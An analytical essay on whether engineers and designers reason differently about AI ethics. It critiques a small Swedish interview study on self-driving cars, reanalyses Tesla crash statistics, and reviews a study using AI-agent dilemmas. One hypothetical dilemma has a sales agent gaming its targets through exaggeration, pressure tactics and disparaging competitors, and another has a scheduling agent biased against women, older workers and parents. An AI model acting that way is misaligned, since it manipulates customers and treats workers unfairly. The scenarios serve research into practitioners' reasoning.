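# How professional background shapes ethical reasoning about AI: engineers who follow rules and designers who start from users

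## Engineers, designers and two ways of approaching AI ethics

In companies, AI ethics means deciding how an AI system may treat the people it affects. Philosophers and lawyers contribute, but many of the decisions fall to practitioners, the people who build, design, manage, test or sell the systems. Some researchers suspect that practitioners from different professions reason about ethics differently because of their backgrounds.

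*Finding differences in perspectives between designers and engineers to develop trustworthy AI* (Larsson and Jönelid, 2023) describes engineers as starting from rules and designers as starting from users. The bachelor's thesis, written at Luleå University of Technology in Sweden, is based on six interviews about self-driving cars. It links engineers with regulations and frameworks such as EU legislation, and designers with users' needs and a wider view of how a badly designed system affects the world around it.

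If engineers and designers do reason differently about ethics, who sits on a team affects which harms it catches. Engineers working alone might ship a system that complies with every regulation but still hurts people the regulations don't mention. Designers working alone might please their customers but annoy everyone who lives nearby. If the two professions don't reason differently, a company that hires a designer to widen its engineers' view will be falsely reassured, and would do better to change the questions that everyone on the team has to answer.

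### Who counts as an engineer or a designer

Engineers here are practitioners who do technical work on models, code, hardware or testing. Designers, including user experience (UX) designers and researchers, work on how people use the system. The thesis divides the two groups in roughly the same way, but it also counts professors of informatics as designers.

Other writers draw the line between engineers and designers differently. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020) defines an engineer as anyone on a project team who influences the system's values, goals, data flows or policies, including product managers and legal scholars. By that definition a UX designer is an engineer, so there is no way to contrast engineers who follow rules with designers who start from users.

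A person's degree, job title and current task may not match. Someone can hold a computer science degree, work as a UX researcher and spend the month sorting training data. *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice* (2022), an article on how software teams use design guidelines for AI, describes UX staff on an email product who have this kind of mixed role. They do a good deal of data work. They work out which users the training data must represent and help create the "ground truth", the correct answers from which a model learns. They also decide what the software should automate and plan what the interface does when the model fails.

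A person's degree may shape what they accept as a good answer, while their job title determines what their employer holds them responsible for and their tasks determine which problems they encounter. A month of watching passengers struggle with an app should change what an engineer notices if tasks are the main influence, but should change little if degrees are.

### A self-driving taxi

People who take a rule-based approach settle ethical questions by checking what laws, standards, company policies or published frameworks require, while those who take a user-centred approach look to what the system's users need, understand and accept.

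Suppose a company plans to run self-driving taxis in a city, and its team must decide what the cars do between rides. They could circle, park, or drive back to a depot. At least four sets of people have a stake in the answer:

- the passenger waiting for a ride
- the pedestrian crossing in front of the car
- other road users, whom empty cars delay
- the taxi drivers whose work the cars replace

An engineer taking the rule-based approach would consult the traffic code, the vehicle safety standards and the company's own safety policy. The engineer would consider the pedestrian and the passenger immediately, because much of road safety law exists to keep people from getting hit or hurt. The engineer would probably consider motorists stuck behind an empty taxi only if the city restricts empty driving, and would be unlikely to consider displaced drivers, since rules about vehicles seldom deal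 with jobs.

A designer taking the user-centred approach would begin with the passenger, asking how long she will wait, whether she understands why the car has stopped, and whether she can make it let her out. The designer would consider the pedestrian next, provided they think of predicting what the car will do at a crossing as a kind of use. They would consider the other two groups late or never, and the passenger's interests may conflict with those groups' interests. For example, the surest way to keep waits short is to have empty cars circling in the busiest streets.

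The displaced drivers are last on both lists, or missing from them. The two approaches suggest this only when someone applies them narrowly, and most real teams presumably mix them.

The order also depends on which rules the engineer consults. *tachAId*, an article about an interactive guide for AI developers, notes that the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI contain seven principles, including societal and environmental well-being. An engineer who took that principle seriously would have to ask about congestion, and arguably about jobs. However, *tachAId* also cites legal scholars who found that the guidelines often lack detail or neglect particular topics.

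Engineers who follow rules may also be doing user-centred work, because some rules require it. Vetter (2026), in *Menschzentrierte KI-Gestaltung*, a German dissertation on human-centred AI, describes ISO 9241-210, the international standard for human-centred design. The standard calls for teams to study the setting in which people will use a system, involve those people in the design, repeat the design cycle and bring in several kinds of expertise. The EU's AI Act also describes AI as a technology that should be "human-centric", and *The European commitment to human-centered technology* urges human-computer interaction researchers to help put the Act into practice.

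The approaches differ in where a person looks for the authority to settle a question, though they may well lead to the same answer. For example, an engineer could request a stop button by citing a legal duty of human oversight, and a designer could request the same button after finding that passengers want one.

### People who never touch the system

Economists call the delay behind an empty taxi an externality, which is a cost or benefit that falls on someone who neither uses nor pays for the system. An externality can be good. For example, cyclists benefit if the taxis brake earlier than human drivers do. The displaced drivers' losses also fit this definition, although economists usually treat losses that arrive through prices and wages separately from losses such as congestion.

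An indirect stakeholder is someone who doesn't use a system but is affected by it. The distinction between direct and indirect stakeholders is central to value sensitive design, a method for taking human values into account throughout the design of a technology. The computer scientist Batya Friedman and her associates developed the method from the 1990s on. Brey (2009) classes it as an approach within computer science, specifically information systems design, and not within ethics. This is slightly at odds with the idea that attention to indirect stakeholders belongs to designers as a profession.

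In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning define direct stakeholders as the people and organisations that interact with a computer system or its output. Indirect stakeholders are everyone else affected by the system's use, and they write that designers often ignore this group. In their example, developers built many computerised medical record systems with insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses in mind, but gave too little thought to patients' privacy.

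In a second case, from their own research, a large screen in a windowless office showed live video of the plaza outside so that the office worker could rest their eyes on a fountain. The worker was a direct stakeholder. The passers-by, who had no choice about appearing on the screen, were indirect stakeholders. The designers could have satisfied the worker without learning anything about whether the passers-by minded.

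In the taxi example, the passenger is a direct stakeholder, and the delayed motorists and displaced drivers are indirect. The pedestrian is a borderline case because she responds to what the car does, but she counts here as indirect because she never chose to use it. The categories describe roles, and one person can fill several, as when the passenger gets out and becomes a pedestrian.

The economic term "external effect" and the design term "indirect stakeholder" overlap but are not equivalent. A patient who pays for hospital care helps pay for the hospital's record system, so her loss of privacy is not strictly an external effect, but she is still an indirect stakeholder.

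A category that includes everyone a system affects is hard to limit. Spiekermann and Winkler, who build on value sensitive design, include neighbourhoods, future generations, animals and nature. Friedman and colleagues concede that for some designs every human being is probably an indirect stakeholder. Their rule of thumb is to give priority to people whom the system affects strongly and to large groups whom it affects somewhat. Displaced taxi drivers would get priority because the effect on them is strong, and delayed motorists because there are many of them, but the rule does not determine which group should come first.

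Drawing up such a list can turn up people whom users and rules would miss. Spiekermann and Winkler describe a start-up that planned to offer medical consultations by video and then refer patients to highly rated specialists. The exercise identified 20 stakeholders. The indirect ones included young doctors, whom the service would tend to pass over because they had not yet built the reputation that earns a good rating. Like the taxi drivers, they would have been easy to miss, since patients would have had little reason to mention them and it is hard to think of a health regulation that would have.

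Spiekermann and Winkler argue from this kind of work that teams should start from values rather than legal rights or user needs. They say that both cover too little, because values such as transparency and human control are not among the established human rights, and many users do not experience a loss of privacy as an unmet need. They are promoting their own method, and a team that starts from values must still decide whose values take priority, but their criticism applies to both the rule-based and the user-centred approach.

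### Two views of what AI is for

Larsson and Jönelid took part of their vocabulary from Jan Auernhammer, a design researcher at Stanford University. They read his *Human-centered AI* (2020) as describing two perspectives on the technology. People with the "rationalistic" view want to advance computer systems that mimic human intelligence. People with the "design" view see AI as a tool for improving human conditions and concentrate on the interaction between humans and computers.

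The computer scientist Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores had used the word "rationalistic" earlier, in their book *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, where the "rationalistic tradition" meant the guiding assumptions of the AI research of their day. Topos Institute's *Care at the Edge of Automation* (2025) summarises the tradition as the view that human intelligence consists in formal operations. Winograd had worked within that tradition when he started out in the AI laboratory at MIT. He later told The Almanac, a Californian newspaper, that he had dropped the assumption that he was modelling human thought, and had come to focus on people "not as cognitive engines, but as beings with needs". His is only one career, but it shows that a technical education need not fix a person's view for life.

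Neither of Auernhammer's two views is about obeying rules, which is a problem for the Swedish claim. *tachAId* describes Auernhammer's framework as having three parts: humanistic design, which concerns people; a "judicial" part, which concerns policies and guidelines; and a rationalistic part, which concerns technology. Regulation belongs to the judicial part. Vetter gives a similar account, in which Auernhammer wants design researchers to test prototypes in real social settings, look for unintended consequences and use what they find to help update outdated laws, so that designers help to write the rules.

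Larsson and Jönelid describe engineers as leaning towards the rationalistic view and also as following regulations, but either claim can be true without the other. An engineer may care about little except how well the model performs and regard regulation as a nuisance, while a designer may consult accessibility law every day. Evidence that engineers are preoccupied with technology does not by itself show that they settle ethical questions by looking up the rules.

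### What interviews can show

Much of the research on this question relies on semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer prepares questions but can also ask follow-ups. The follow-ups are the method's main strength. An engineer who is asked why the empty taxis should park outside the centre might answer that the city requires it. The interviewer can then ask what she would do if the city did not. She may say the cars should still park there because they would otherwise block the buses, which shows that her underlying reason was concern for other people, or she may say they could park anywhere, which shows that her reason was the rule itself. A tick-box questionnaire would probably have recorded the same answer in both cases.

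Researchers often use thematic analysis to study the transcripts. They label passages and group the labels into recurring themes. For example, they might label "The city requires it" as an "appeal to regulation" and group it with remarks about company policy under a theme such as "rules as authority". This is a reasonable way to find out how people justify their choices and which justifications sound natural to them. However, the analyst's expectations can influence the labels and themes, especially when the analyst already knows which speaker is the engineer.

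Interviews are a poor guide to how common a view is. Researchers usually pick interviewees for their experience and their willingness to talk, and the groups are small. Even with random selection, if half of all engineers favoured rules, a group of three would all favour them one time in eight.

Comparing interviews cannot establish what causes any difference between engineers and designers. The engineers in a sample may be older than the designers or work in a more heavily regulated industry, and either could explain the difference. Separating these influences requires an experiment or a larger sample in which each influence is measured.

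What people say about their work can also differ from what they do. Friedman and colleagues advise researchers to check whether the two match, and list observing and measuring behaviour among the ways to study a technology in use. An engineer who says she follows the rules may have spent the previous week persuading her manager to slow the taxis down near a school, where no rule required it. An interviewer would hear about that only if the engineer thought to mention it.

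## Six interviews about self-driving cars in Sweden

Larsson and Jönelid wanted to learn how designers and engineers differ on ethics when they develop self-driving cars together, and how a company could reduce those differences. They knew of no clear evidence that the two professions differ, so they chose to do an exploratory study, which suits a new topic and produces hypotheses for other researchers to test.

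In March and early April 2023, the researchers interviewed three people they counted as designers and three they counted as engineers. The online interviews lasted 28 minutes on average, so the study draws on less than three hours of conversation. The discussion centred on level 4 cars, which drive themselves but only in certain places or conditions. The industry's automation scale runs from 0 (the driver does everything) to 5 (the car drives itself everywhere).

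| Interviewee | Background |
|---|---|
| Designer A | Human-centred design and evaluation of digital innovations |
| Designer B | Effects of IT on individuals, organisations and society, especially in rural areas; e-government |
| Designer C | User experience at a leading transport company |
| Engineer A | Systems that combine software with machinery; active systems for trucks, cars and race cars |
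| Engineer B | Project manager for digital services and embedded intelligent systems |
| Engineer C | Head of research, with a focus on the context in which AI systems operate |

Most of the interviewees were professors or lecturers at Swedish universities. The others worked in the car industry and had taken part in at least one AI project. So much of what the six said was probably about development in general rather than a car they were building at the time.

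Larsson and Jönelid asked each interviewee to describe their work, then assigned them to a group without asking which one they would have chosen. Some of the descriptions would fit either group. A head of research who studies the context around AI systems could be classed as a designer about as easily as a professor of informatics could. So few people were interviewed that moving one would change a third of a group.

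With the groups settled, the two students looked for notable differences between them, knowing which group each speaker belonged to. They sorted their findings mainly under transparency, reliability and safety, which they had taken from the literature as the three pillars of trustworthy AI.

### Where the interviewees disagreed

The engineers and designers differed most on transparency, especially on whether the car should explain its decisions to the person inside it. Engineer A thought certification was enough: "The end user does not need to know how it works." Engineer B imagined riding as a passenger, complained about the pinging and the obscure symbols in today's cars, and said, "I just want the car to go forward." Designer B wanted openness because "a lot of people still don't understand the technology". Designer A was angry that carmakers collect data from a car without telling its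 owner what they take.

Larsson and Jönelid conclude that engineers care about transparency for developers, who have to inspect how the system works, and neglect transparency for users. They add that teams usually develop the two kinds of transparency separately.

The quotations support this conclusion less than they appear to. Designer A's complaint is about privacy and ownership, and an engineer could share it while still thinking that nobody needs to know why the car just braked. Engineer B's objection amounts to a user-centred argument for showing less. It also echoes the interview guide, which includes a question about whether the driver should always be able to see why the car made a decision, followed by the suggestion that the driver may not care as long as the car gets from A to B safely and ethically.

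Engineer C does not fit the pattern. This interviewee took transparency to mean that "you can explain why things happen", rather than that people are shown the code. Designer A made much the same point, warning that users do not understand diagrams, statistics or algorithms. So at most two of the three engineers held the view that the thesis attributes to engineers.

Part of the disagreement may depend on whether the person in the car ever has to take over. Someone who is only a passenger can reasonably ignore the car's reasons for changing lanes, but someone whose car hands back control at the start of a dirt road needs to know why and how soon they must take over. Larsson and Jönelid describe level 4 cars in their results as needing human intervention in some weather and on some roads, so the interviewees may have been picturing different situations. The students also accept that constant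 explanations would distract people, and think explanations matter most when the user disagrees with the car or after a collision. A record that the owner could read after a crash might satisfy Designer B without annoying Engineer B.

The thesis discusses transparency for users and developers. Nobody in these exchanges mentions pedestrians, who are neither but might want some sign that the car has seen them.

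The engineers were more willing than the designers to trust a car once it had passed the relevant tests, even if it was still a trial version. Engineer A counted on "testing bodies and the press" to expose any faults. The designers wanted to see many people use the car first, and Designer C suggested waiting about a year. Designer B found it hard to imagine riding without a driver: "I don't see anyone who can brake or swerve". Some designers would trust a car sooner if a company they knew, such as Volvo, had made it.

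Most of this is about whether the interviewees would ride in the car as consumers, which doesn't show how carefully they would develop one. Waiting for wide use also raises an ethical problem that the thesis does not discuss, because somebody has to ride in the car during that first year and everyone else has to share the road with it.

Technical workers do not always trust the technology either. The Next Web's *The people who trained Tesla's self-driving AI won't ride in it* (2026) summarises a Reuters investigation of Full Self-Driving, a Tesla system that steers and brakes while the driver supervises. Reuters interviewed nine former data labellers, who had reviewed driving footage to train the software, and seven said they would not ride in a Tesla using it. They had routinely watched it speed and make mistakes. Former employees who talk to reporters are not a typical sample. Still, their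 distrust seems to come more from what they saw at work than from which side of the business they worked on.

The engineers and designers disagreed least about safety. Larsson and Jönelid report that both groups considered it highly important and wanted to do as little harm as possible to people, animals and the environment. They quote nothing from the interviews to support this.

### The claim about rules and users

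In two sentences at the start of the results, the students claim that engineers follow rules, while designers start from users and see wider effects. There they also mention a different hypothesis, which they could not confirm, that people with long careers in industry take a narrower view of ethics than recent graduates do. They don't repeat the claim about rules and users in the abstract or the conclusion. In the conclusion, they write that designers prioritize transparency and engineers prioritize reliability.

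In the printed quotations, only Engineer A appeals to rules, and Engineers B and C mention none. Engineer A said that the vehicle "needs to be certified", and that once traffic regulations cover autonomous vehicles, "you get more trust that things actually work". Engineer A made the remark about regulations when asked whether impressive technology alone could win people's trust, so it shows what Engineer A thinks would reassure the public. We can't infer from it how Engineer A would decide whether a car should brake for a cyclist at the expense of the passenger's comfort.

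Later in the thesis, Larsson and Jönelid write that engineers and designers often disagree about how to handle ethics in their projects, and typically turn to EU guidelines and the project's customer to settle the matter. Both groups thought there were already enough frameworks and laws. They wanted universities or employers to teach the existing ones, because project teams tend to ignore the guidelines or only half understand them.

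If designers settle ethical disputes by consulting EU guidelines, doing so does not set engineers apart. Engineers may do it sooner or more often, but the thesis gives no counts. Customers further complicate the comparison because they are often not the users. When a carmaker orders software from a supplier, the carmaker is the customer and whoever sits in the car is the user. A team that does what the carmaker wants is following neither the rule-based approach nor the user-centred one.

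Larsson and Jönelid also asked whether humans are the weakest link, and whether developers should put humans or technical feasibility at the centre. The answers should have differed by profession if engineers had a rationalistic outlook, in Auernhammer's sense, and designers did not. Most interviewees in both professions agreed that humans were the weakest link. One person objected that if a system cannot cope with human drivers in traffic, the system may be the weakest link, but Larsson and Jönelid do not say whether this was a designer or an engineer. Both designers and engineers wanted users to keep some control while the AI takes over tasks it does faster and more accurately.

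The students, Larsson and Jönelid, also asked whether a car should adapt its driving to the driver's emotions, for example by going faster when the driver is stressed. Everyone agreed that being late for work was no reason to speed. Opinions varied about elderly drivers who cannot handle a car's speed and about emergencies in which someone has to reach a hospital quickly. Larsson and Jönelid saw no pattern by profession, and the answers seemed to depend on personal traits and on whether people had elderly relatives. They considered the question philosophical and reported it in the discussion instead of the results. But it came closer to a moral dilemma than their other questions, because a car that speeds to a hospital puts other road users at risk for the sake of its passenger. A difference between the professions ought to show in this kind of conflict.

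### External effects and the interview questions

None of the quotations in the thesis is about harm to people outside the car. The interviewees talk about passengers, owners, public trust and the technology. The students raise wider effects themselves. Their introduction mentions job losses and greenhouse gas emissions, and their theory chapter discusses a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists. In the results, they argue that a designer's mindset could help with environmental impact, but this follows a passage about a handbook on design thinking, and they quote no designer on the subject. The students may have heard relevant remarks that they didn't quote, but readers cannot check because the thesis includes the interview questions and no transcripts.

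If the designers did talk more about society, Designer B's job is a likely reason. Designer B studies how IT affects individuals, organisations and society, with a focus on rural areas, and anyone who does that work will probably bring up society in an interview, whether they are called a designer or an engineer. The thesis includes no engineer with the same speciality. Engineer C, who studies the context in which AI systems operate, comes closest, and is also the engineer who sounds most like the designers. A fairer comparison would pair designers and engineers who study the same thing.

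The contrast between rules and users may have come from the interview guide. Question 6 asks whether ethics would be easier to account for with "clear guidelines", or whether developers should adapt using "a human-centered approach". Anyone who would use guidelines to protect users has to reject that choice before answering. Other questions ask how the responsibilities of designers and engineers differ, which invites people to repeat what they have heard about the two professions. The interviewees received the questions in advance, so they had time to notice what the study was about.

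Larsson and Jönelid defend the questions as open-ended and unbiased, and point out that they asked everyone the same ones. That helps somewhat, because a loaded question put to everyone cannot by itself explain why engineers and designers answer differently. But it can reduce many ways of reasoning to two, so that small differences in emphasis may look like opposing positions.

Chance could also produce a split between the professions. Suppose that three of the six interviewees hold some opinion for reasons unrelated to their profession. There are 20 ways to choose three people out of six, and in two of them all three share a profession, so a perfect split would appear one time in ten. If the students examined six unrelated topics like this, they would have had a 47% chance of finding at least one perfect split. The split they found on transparency was not perfect, because of Engineer C.

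The thesis also contains a chart that scores both professions on transparency, reliability and safety from 0 to 1. A score of 0.8 or more means high importance, and a score below 0.4 means low importance. Larsson and Jönelid do not explain how they derived the scores from the interviews, and their interview guide includes no rating questions. They also describe the scale inconsistently. In one place it represents how important each profession considers a topic, in another it includes how much each profession knows, and they also say a high score means that end users understand the profession's perspective better. The chart is best treated as an illustration of the students' impressions.

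### The authors' defence and their recommendations

Larsson and Jönelid acknowledge that the small sample may affect the study's reliability. They believe they can still generalise because, towards the end, people with similar backgrounds began to give similar answers. Researchers often treat such repetition as a sign that they can stop interviewing, but in a group of three it means only that the second or third person agreed with whoever came before. Judging by the dates on the quotations, the last interview was with Engineer C, whose account of transparency differed from the other engineers'. The students call for more participants from more companies.

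They recommend that designers and engineers work together on explanations for users and for developers, and that end users take part. They also want designers to join in testing, so that they understand the technology better and trust it more, and experts to help shape regulation. Companies should run workshops and set up mixed teams that include ethicists, and designers and engineers should be taught ethics as part of their education. The students would like schools to start teaching responsible AI as early as elementary school.

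They say that nobody has tried these strategies in the field, and they suggest how a company could test them. It could put one mixed team through a workshop and compare its members' perspectives with those of a team that had no workshop. It could also give people realistic dilemmas and see how their answers change over time.

The comparison between teams is a sensible start, but it would measure whether colleagues come to think alike, which is good only if they converge on the better view. If designers notice harms that engineers miss, a workshop that leads everyone to the engineers' opinion would remove the disagreement and make the product worse. It would be more informative to hide several known problems in a design, including some that affect people who never use the car, and count how many each team finds.

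### Tesla's accident figures

To support their finding that the professions agree about safety, Larsson and Jönelid cite Tesla's Vehicle Safety Report. By their reading, the average American driver has an accident every 500,000 miles, while a car on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, has one every 5 million. They conclude that Autopilot is ten times safer.

Even if the figure were correct, it couldn't be used to tell whether designers and engineers agree. It also concerns Autopilot, a level 2 system, which steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road and stands ready to take over. Autopilot's accident record therefore depends on both the software and the driver, whereas the interviewees were discussing cars that can drive on their own.

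Much of the tenfold gap exists even without Autopilot. According to Tesla's *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety*, in the last quarter of 2022 Teslas crashed once every 4.85 million miles with Autopilot and once every 1.40 million miles without it, a ratio of about three and a half. The rest of the gap is between Teslas driven without Autopilot and the average American car, which is older and has a different sort of driver.

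The ratio of crash rates between Teslas with and without Autopilot is misleading too, because people use Autopilot mostly on fast roads, where crashes per mile are rarer. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, adjusted for this. He used an earlier study's finding that 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 miles per hour, compared with 30% of miles without Autopilot. He treated these roads as freeways. Data on ordinary American drivers showed about 2.01 times as many crashes per mile on other roads as on freeways.

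If the crash rate is *f* on freeways and 2.01*f* on other roads, a car that does 93% of its miles on freeways has an overall rate of 0.93*f* + 0.07 × 2.01*f*, or about 1.07*f*. Autopilot's reported rate in the first quarter of 2021 was 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles, which makes *f* about 22.3. American drivers in the data did 28% of their miles on freeways, and with that mix Autopilot's rate would be 0.28*f* + 0.72 × 2.01*f*, or about 38.6. The rate for Teslas without Autopilot rises only from 48.8 to 49.5, because their mix of roads was already close to the ordinary one. Autopilot's advantage in that quarter therefore falls from 51% to 22%.

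Over the eleven quarters Goodall examined, the average advantage fell from 43% to 10%, and Autopilot did worse in two of them. Tesla owners also tended to be in safer age groups, and adjusting for age raised the estimated crash rates by about 11%. The results depend on mileage data collected mainly around Boston in or before early 2018, and on the assumption that freeways are safer for Teslas by the same factor as for other cars. The article appeared on 1 March 2023, a month before the students retrieved Tesla's figures.

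Goodall could not compare Autopilot with the general public because Tesla's threshold for counting a crash was unclear. Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag or other active restraint deployed. A car can hit a pedestrian without setting off its airbags, so this count can leave out some pedestrians, whom designers are supposed to be better at noticing.

Tesla had also revised its past figures in January 2023. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) compared the old and new versions. For the first quarter of 2021, Tesla had originally reported 48.8 crashes per 100 million miles for cars without Autopilot but with safety features such as automatic emergency braking switched on, and 102.2 for cars with neither. The revised report merged these groups and put their rate at 101.6, as though almost everyone had turned the safety features off. But emergency braking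 turns on by default at the start of every drive, and a survey of cars from other makers had found 93% of comparable systems turned on. Goodall considered several explanations, including missing data, but could not determine which was right. The higher rate for cars without Autopilot makes Autopilot look safer by comparison.

Similar problems affect Tesla's newer claims about Full Self-Driving. Two US senators object in a letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026) that Tesla compares crashes that set off an airbag in its own cars with a national figure for crashes that required towing, many of which are milder. Tesla also counts a crash only if the system was active in the five seconds before it, while the federal regulator's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading 'Full Self-Driving' safety data to European regulators* (2026), Tesla presented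 its statistics to Swedish and Dutch regulators, and independent traffic-safety researchers called the statistics misleading marketing.

Outsiders cannot easily calculate a better rate, because the US regulator collects crash reports but does not require companies to report how far their cars have driven. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes further deaths in crashes where one of the systems was reportedly active, but death counts without mileage do not show whether the systems are safer or more dangerous than a human driver.

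In an independent study of other makers' level 2 systems, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2024) found little sign in insurance claims and police records that they prevent crashes. Nissans with lane-centring did have fewer crashes than similar cars without it, but the advantage was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little use for the system, so something else was probably responsible. Better headlights, which were more common on the cars with lane-centring, are one possible explanation. The study covered Nissans and BMWs that were five to eleven years old, and newer systems may do better.

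The evidence is much stronger for driverless cars, which are closer to what the six interviewees were discussing. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises several studies of Waymo's robotaxis. In 2024 Kusano, who works at Waymo, and colleagues reported that over 7.1 million miles the cars had 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than expected from human benchmarks. A later comparison over 56.7 million miles found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Another group found substantial reductions using insurance claims.

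Crash rates leave out some of the harm self-driving cars do to people outside them. In a letter, Senator Markey's office complains that the regulator's crash data omit cars that freeze and block emergency vehicles. The letter cites an April 2026 news report in which officials said five Waymo cars had got in the way of first responders during a shooting.

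## Eleven practitioners and three dilemmas about AI agents

Larsson and Jönelid mostly collected opinions about cars, trust and the two professions. Roberts and Zarrin (2025), in *From Values to Frameworks*, gave practitioners decisions to make about AI agents and then pressed them for their reasons. AI agents are systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. The study was Theodore Roberts's research project at Dartmouth College in the United States. Bahram Zarrin, who directs a Microsoft research hub in Denmark, was one of his two advisers.

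Roberts held 30-minute interviews with eleven people who develop, market or sell AI agents. He asked them which job title suited them best, so, unlike the Swedish students, he didn't have to decide for himself who was an engineer. He wanted to know which values they would put first from a list of twelve in an earlier survey, but most of them hardly relied on values and talked instead about the law, company policy and business practice. The kinds of justification they gave became his main result.

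### The dilemmas

The dilemmas concern agents that a technology company sells to other businesses. Each begins mildly and gets worse, and Roberts kept asking whether the new information changed the participant's answer.

In one dilemma, a sales agent has instructions to make as many sales as possible each quarter. The company that bought the agent complains that all its salespeople now earn the maximum bonus because the agent has found a way to "beat" the system. The agent exaggerates, rushes people into decisions, follows up constantly and runs down competitors. None of this is illegal, but complaints soar and the company's clients leave. A colleague then points out that some of the best human salespeople do the same things, and suggests letting each company choose how aggressive its agent is. Participants had to say where the limit should lie, and whether an agent should meet a higher standard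 than a person.

In another dilemma, a scheduling agent assigns workers to jobs based on past performance, location and availability. Some workers get more jobs than others, and the gap may grow over time. Correcting for this would make the schedule less efficient. Participants then learn that employers use the agent's recommendations to decide on bonuses, promotions and performance ratings, which can lead to dismissal. Later they learn that the agent favours people who will work overtime and irregular hours, which in practice means men, younger workers and people without children. In the last step, the affected workers go to the press, although the agent passed all required reviews.

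The remaining dilemma is about a purchasing agent that chooses suppliers. Its maker has added a measure that counts the cost of suppliers' emissions, and the agent has moved some of a client's orders to cleaner suppliers. The client, unaware of the change, complains about higher costs and delays and assumes there is a bug. Participants first say what they would do in their own jobs. Next, they imagine being an executive who can make the measure compulsory, on by default, or off by default. Finally, they say, as citizens, how AI systems in general should handle sustainability.

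Asking the same person to answer as an employee, an executive and a citizen could show whether people reason from their position or their training. But the question changes with the position, so either change could explain a different answer. There was also little time to explore people's reasons, because the three dilemmas have ten parts, which leaves less than three minutes for each part after introductions.

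Roberts told participants to assume that everyone had given any legally required consent and that the people setting up each agent fully understood how it would work. He also wrote the dilemmas so that nobody needed to apply a law. This makes the study useful for learning what people do when no rule applies, but poorly suited to learning whether engineers follow rules in their ordinary work. An engineer who would normally check discrimination law before releasing the scheduling agent has little to check here. The assumption of full understanding also fits badly with a client who mistakes a new feature for a bug.

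### Three kinds of reasoning

Roberts used thematic analysis, labelling transcript passages that contained ethical reasoning or mentioned a value. He identified three "frameworks", or ways of interpreting a situation and justifying a decision, and then assigned them to the answers part by part.

People who reasoned in a customer-centric way asked whether something was legal and what the customer wanted. They tended to see an agent as a neutral tool whose users are responsible for what happens. Participant 2, a product manager, thought customers are often "closer to the decision-making process", and mentioned revenue and long-term customer satisfaction.

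People who reasoned in a design-centric way looked for technical safeguards, transparency and human oversight, often in line with the company's policy on responsible AI. Participant 3, an engineering manager, wanted the agent to detect when its own strategy was "not good". Participant 8, a software engineer, wanted the agent to offer suggestions and a human to make the final decision.

People whose reasoning was ethics-centric appealed openly to morality, fairness or the good of society, and were willing to go beyond what law or policy requires. "It doesn't need to be illegal to be wrong," said Participant 1, a product manager. Participant 6, an applied scientist, considered the scheduling agent unfair if its choices correlated with gender, parental status or age.

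"Design-centric" here means building safeguards and company policy into the product, as in the phrase "safety by design". The label is easy to misread because it doesn't refer to designers or to starting from users, and Roberts and Zarrin found the approach mainly among people in technical roles. "Customer-centric" is misleading too, because here, as in the car industry, the customer may not be the user. The employer buys the scheduling agent, a dispatcher may operate it, and the workers follow the schedule. A designer taking the user-centred approach might interview the dispatcher and perhaps the workers, while a customer-centric colleague could ask only the employer.

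The rule-based approach doesn't match any one of the three kinds of reasoning either. Roberts and Zarrin associate legality and compliance with customer-centric reasoning, but in their conclusion they also list compliance under design-centric reasoning. Someone who says "we have to comply" could therefore be classified as customer-centric or design-centric.

Many other answers must have been hard to classify. Suppose a participant says that a manager should approve the schedule before it affects anyone's pay. That answer is design-centric if the reason is human oversight, customer-centric if it is that the employer should decide, and ethics-centric if it is that workers deserve to have a person judge them. Roberts reserved the ethics-centric label for people who explicitly brought up morality or the greater good, so an engineer who asks for a safeguard because she is worried about the workers,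 but talks only about the safeguard, would count as design-centric.

Roberts apparently coded the responses alone, since he writes "I categorized" and recommends that future researchers code together or check whether different coders agree. He acknowledges that some answers fit several categories, and that his leaning towards value-based ethics may have affected the questions and his reading of the replies.

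### Who reasoned how

Roberts and Zarrin report that most participants relied mainly on one kind of reasoning throughout the interview. They quote or discuss nine of the eleven individually.

| Participant | Job | Kind of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Product manager | Ethics-centric in eight of the ten parts |
| 2 | Product manager | Usually customer-centric |
| 3 | Engineering manager | Quoted as design-centric, later called customer-focused |
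| 4 | Software engineer | Quoted as customer-centric |
| 6 | Applied scientist | Quoted as ethics-centric |
| 7 | Product manager | Design-centric |
| 8 | Software engineer | Quoted as design-centric |
| 9 | UI/UX designer | Ethics-centric |
| 10 | Software engineer | Design-centric |

The authors report that technical people often leaned towards design-centric reasoning, while product and project managers split between customer-centric and ethics-centric reasoning. Participant 7 is an exception, and the three product managers in the table each reason differently.

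The classification of Participant 3 is a bigger problem. Roberts and Zarrin quote this engineering manager to illustrate design-centric reasoning, then cite the same person as someone who "remained Customer-focused". Either one of the labels is wrong, or Participant 3 gave mostly customer-centric answers and a few design-centric ones, in which case the design-centric quotations are not typical of this person.

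The evidence that technical staff tend to be design-centric is weak, whichever label Participant 3 gets. Five of the nine people in the table have technical jobs. If Participant 3 is customer-centric, three of the nine are design-centric, and two of those three are technical. Assigning the three design-centric labels at random would give at least two to technical people 60% of the time. If Participant 3 is design-centric, random labelling would produce a pattern at least as strong 36% of the time. The two participants missing from the table could strengthen the pattern, but whatever their jobs and labels, random labelling would still match it more than one time in six. Roberts and Zarrin say that the sample is too small to generalise from and that the link with job roles needs more research.

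Each participant relied mainly on one kind of reasoning, which is more striking, though the interviews may exaggerate it. Someone who has just defended a position and is then asked "does this change your answer?" may stick to the same argument to avoid looking inconsistent. A coder who already thinks of a participant as the ethical one may also interpret the next answer that way. Showing that these are lasting habits would require interviewing the same people again some months later, with different dilemmas and a coder who did not know their earlier answers.

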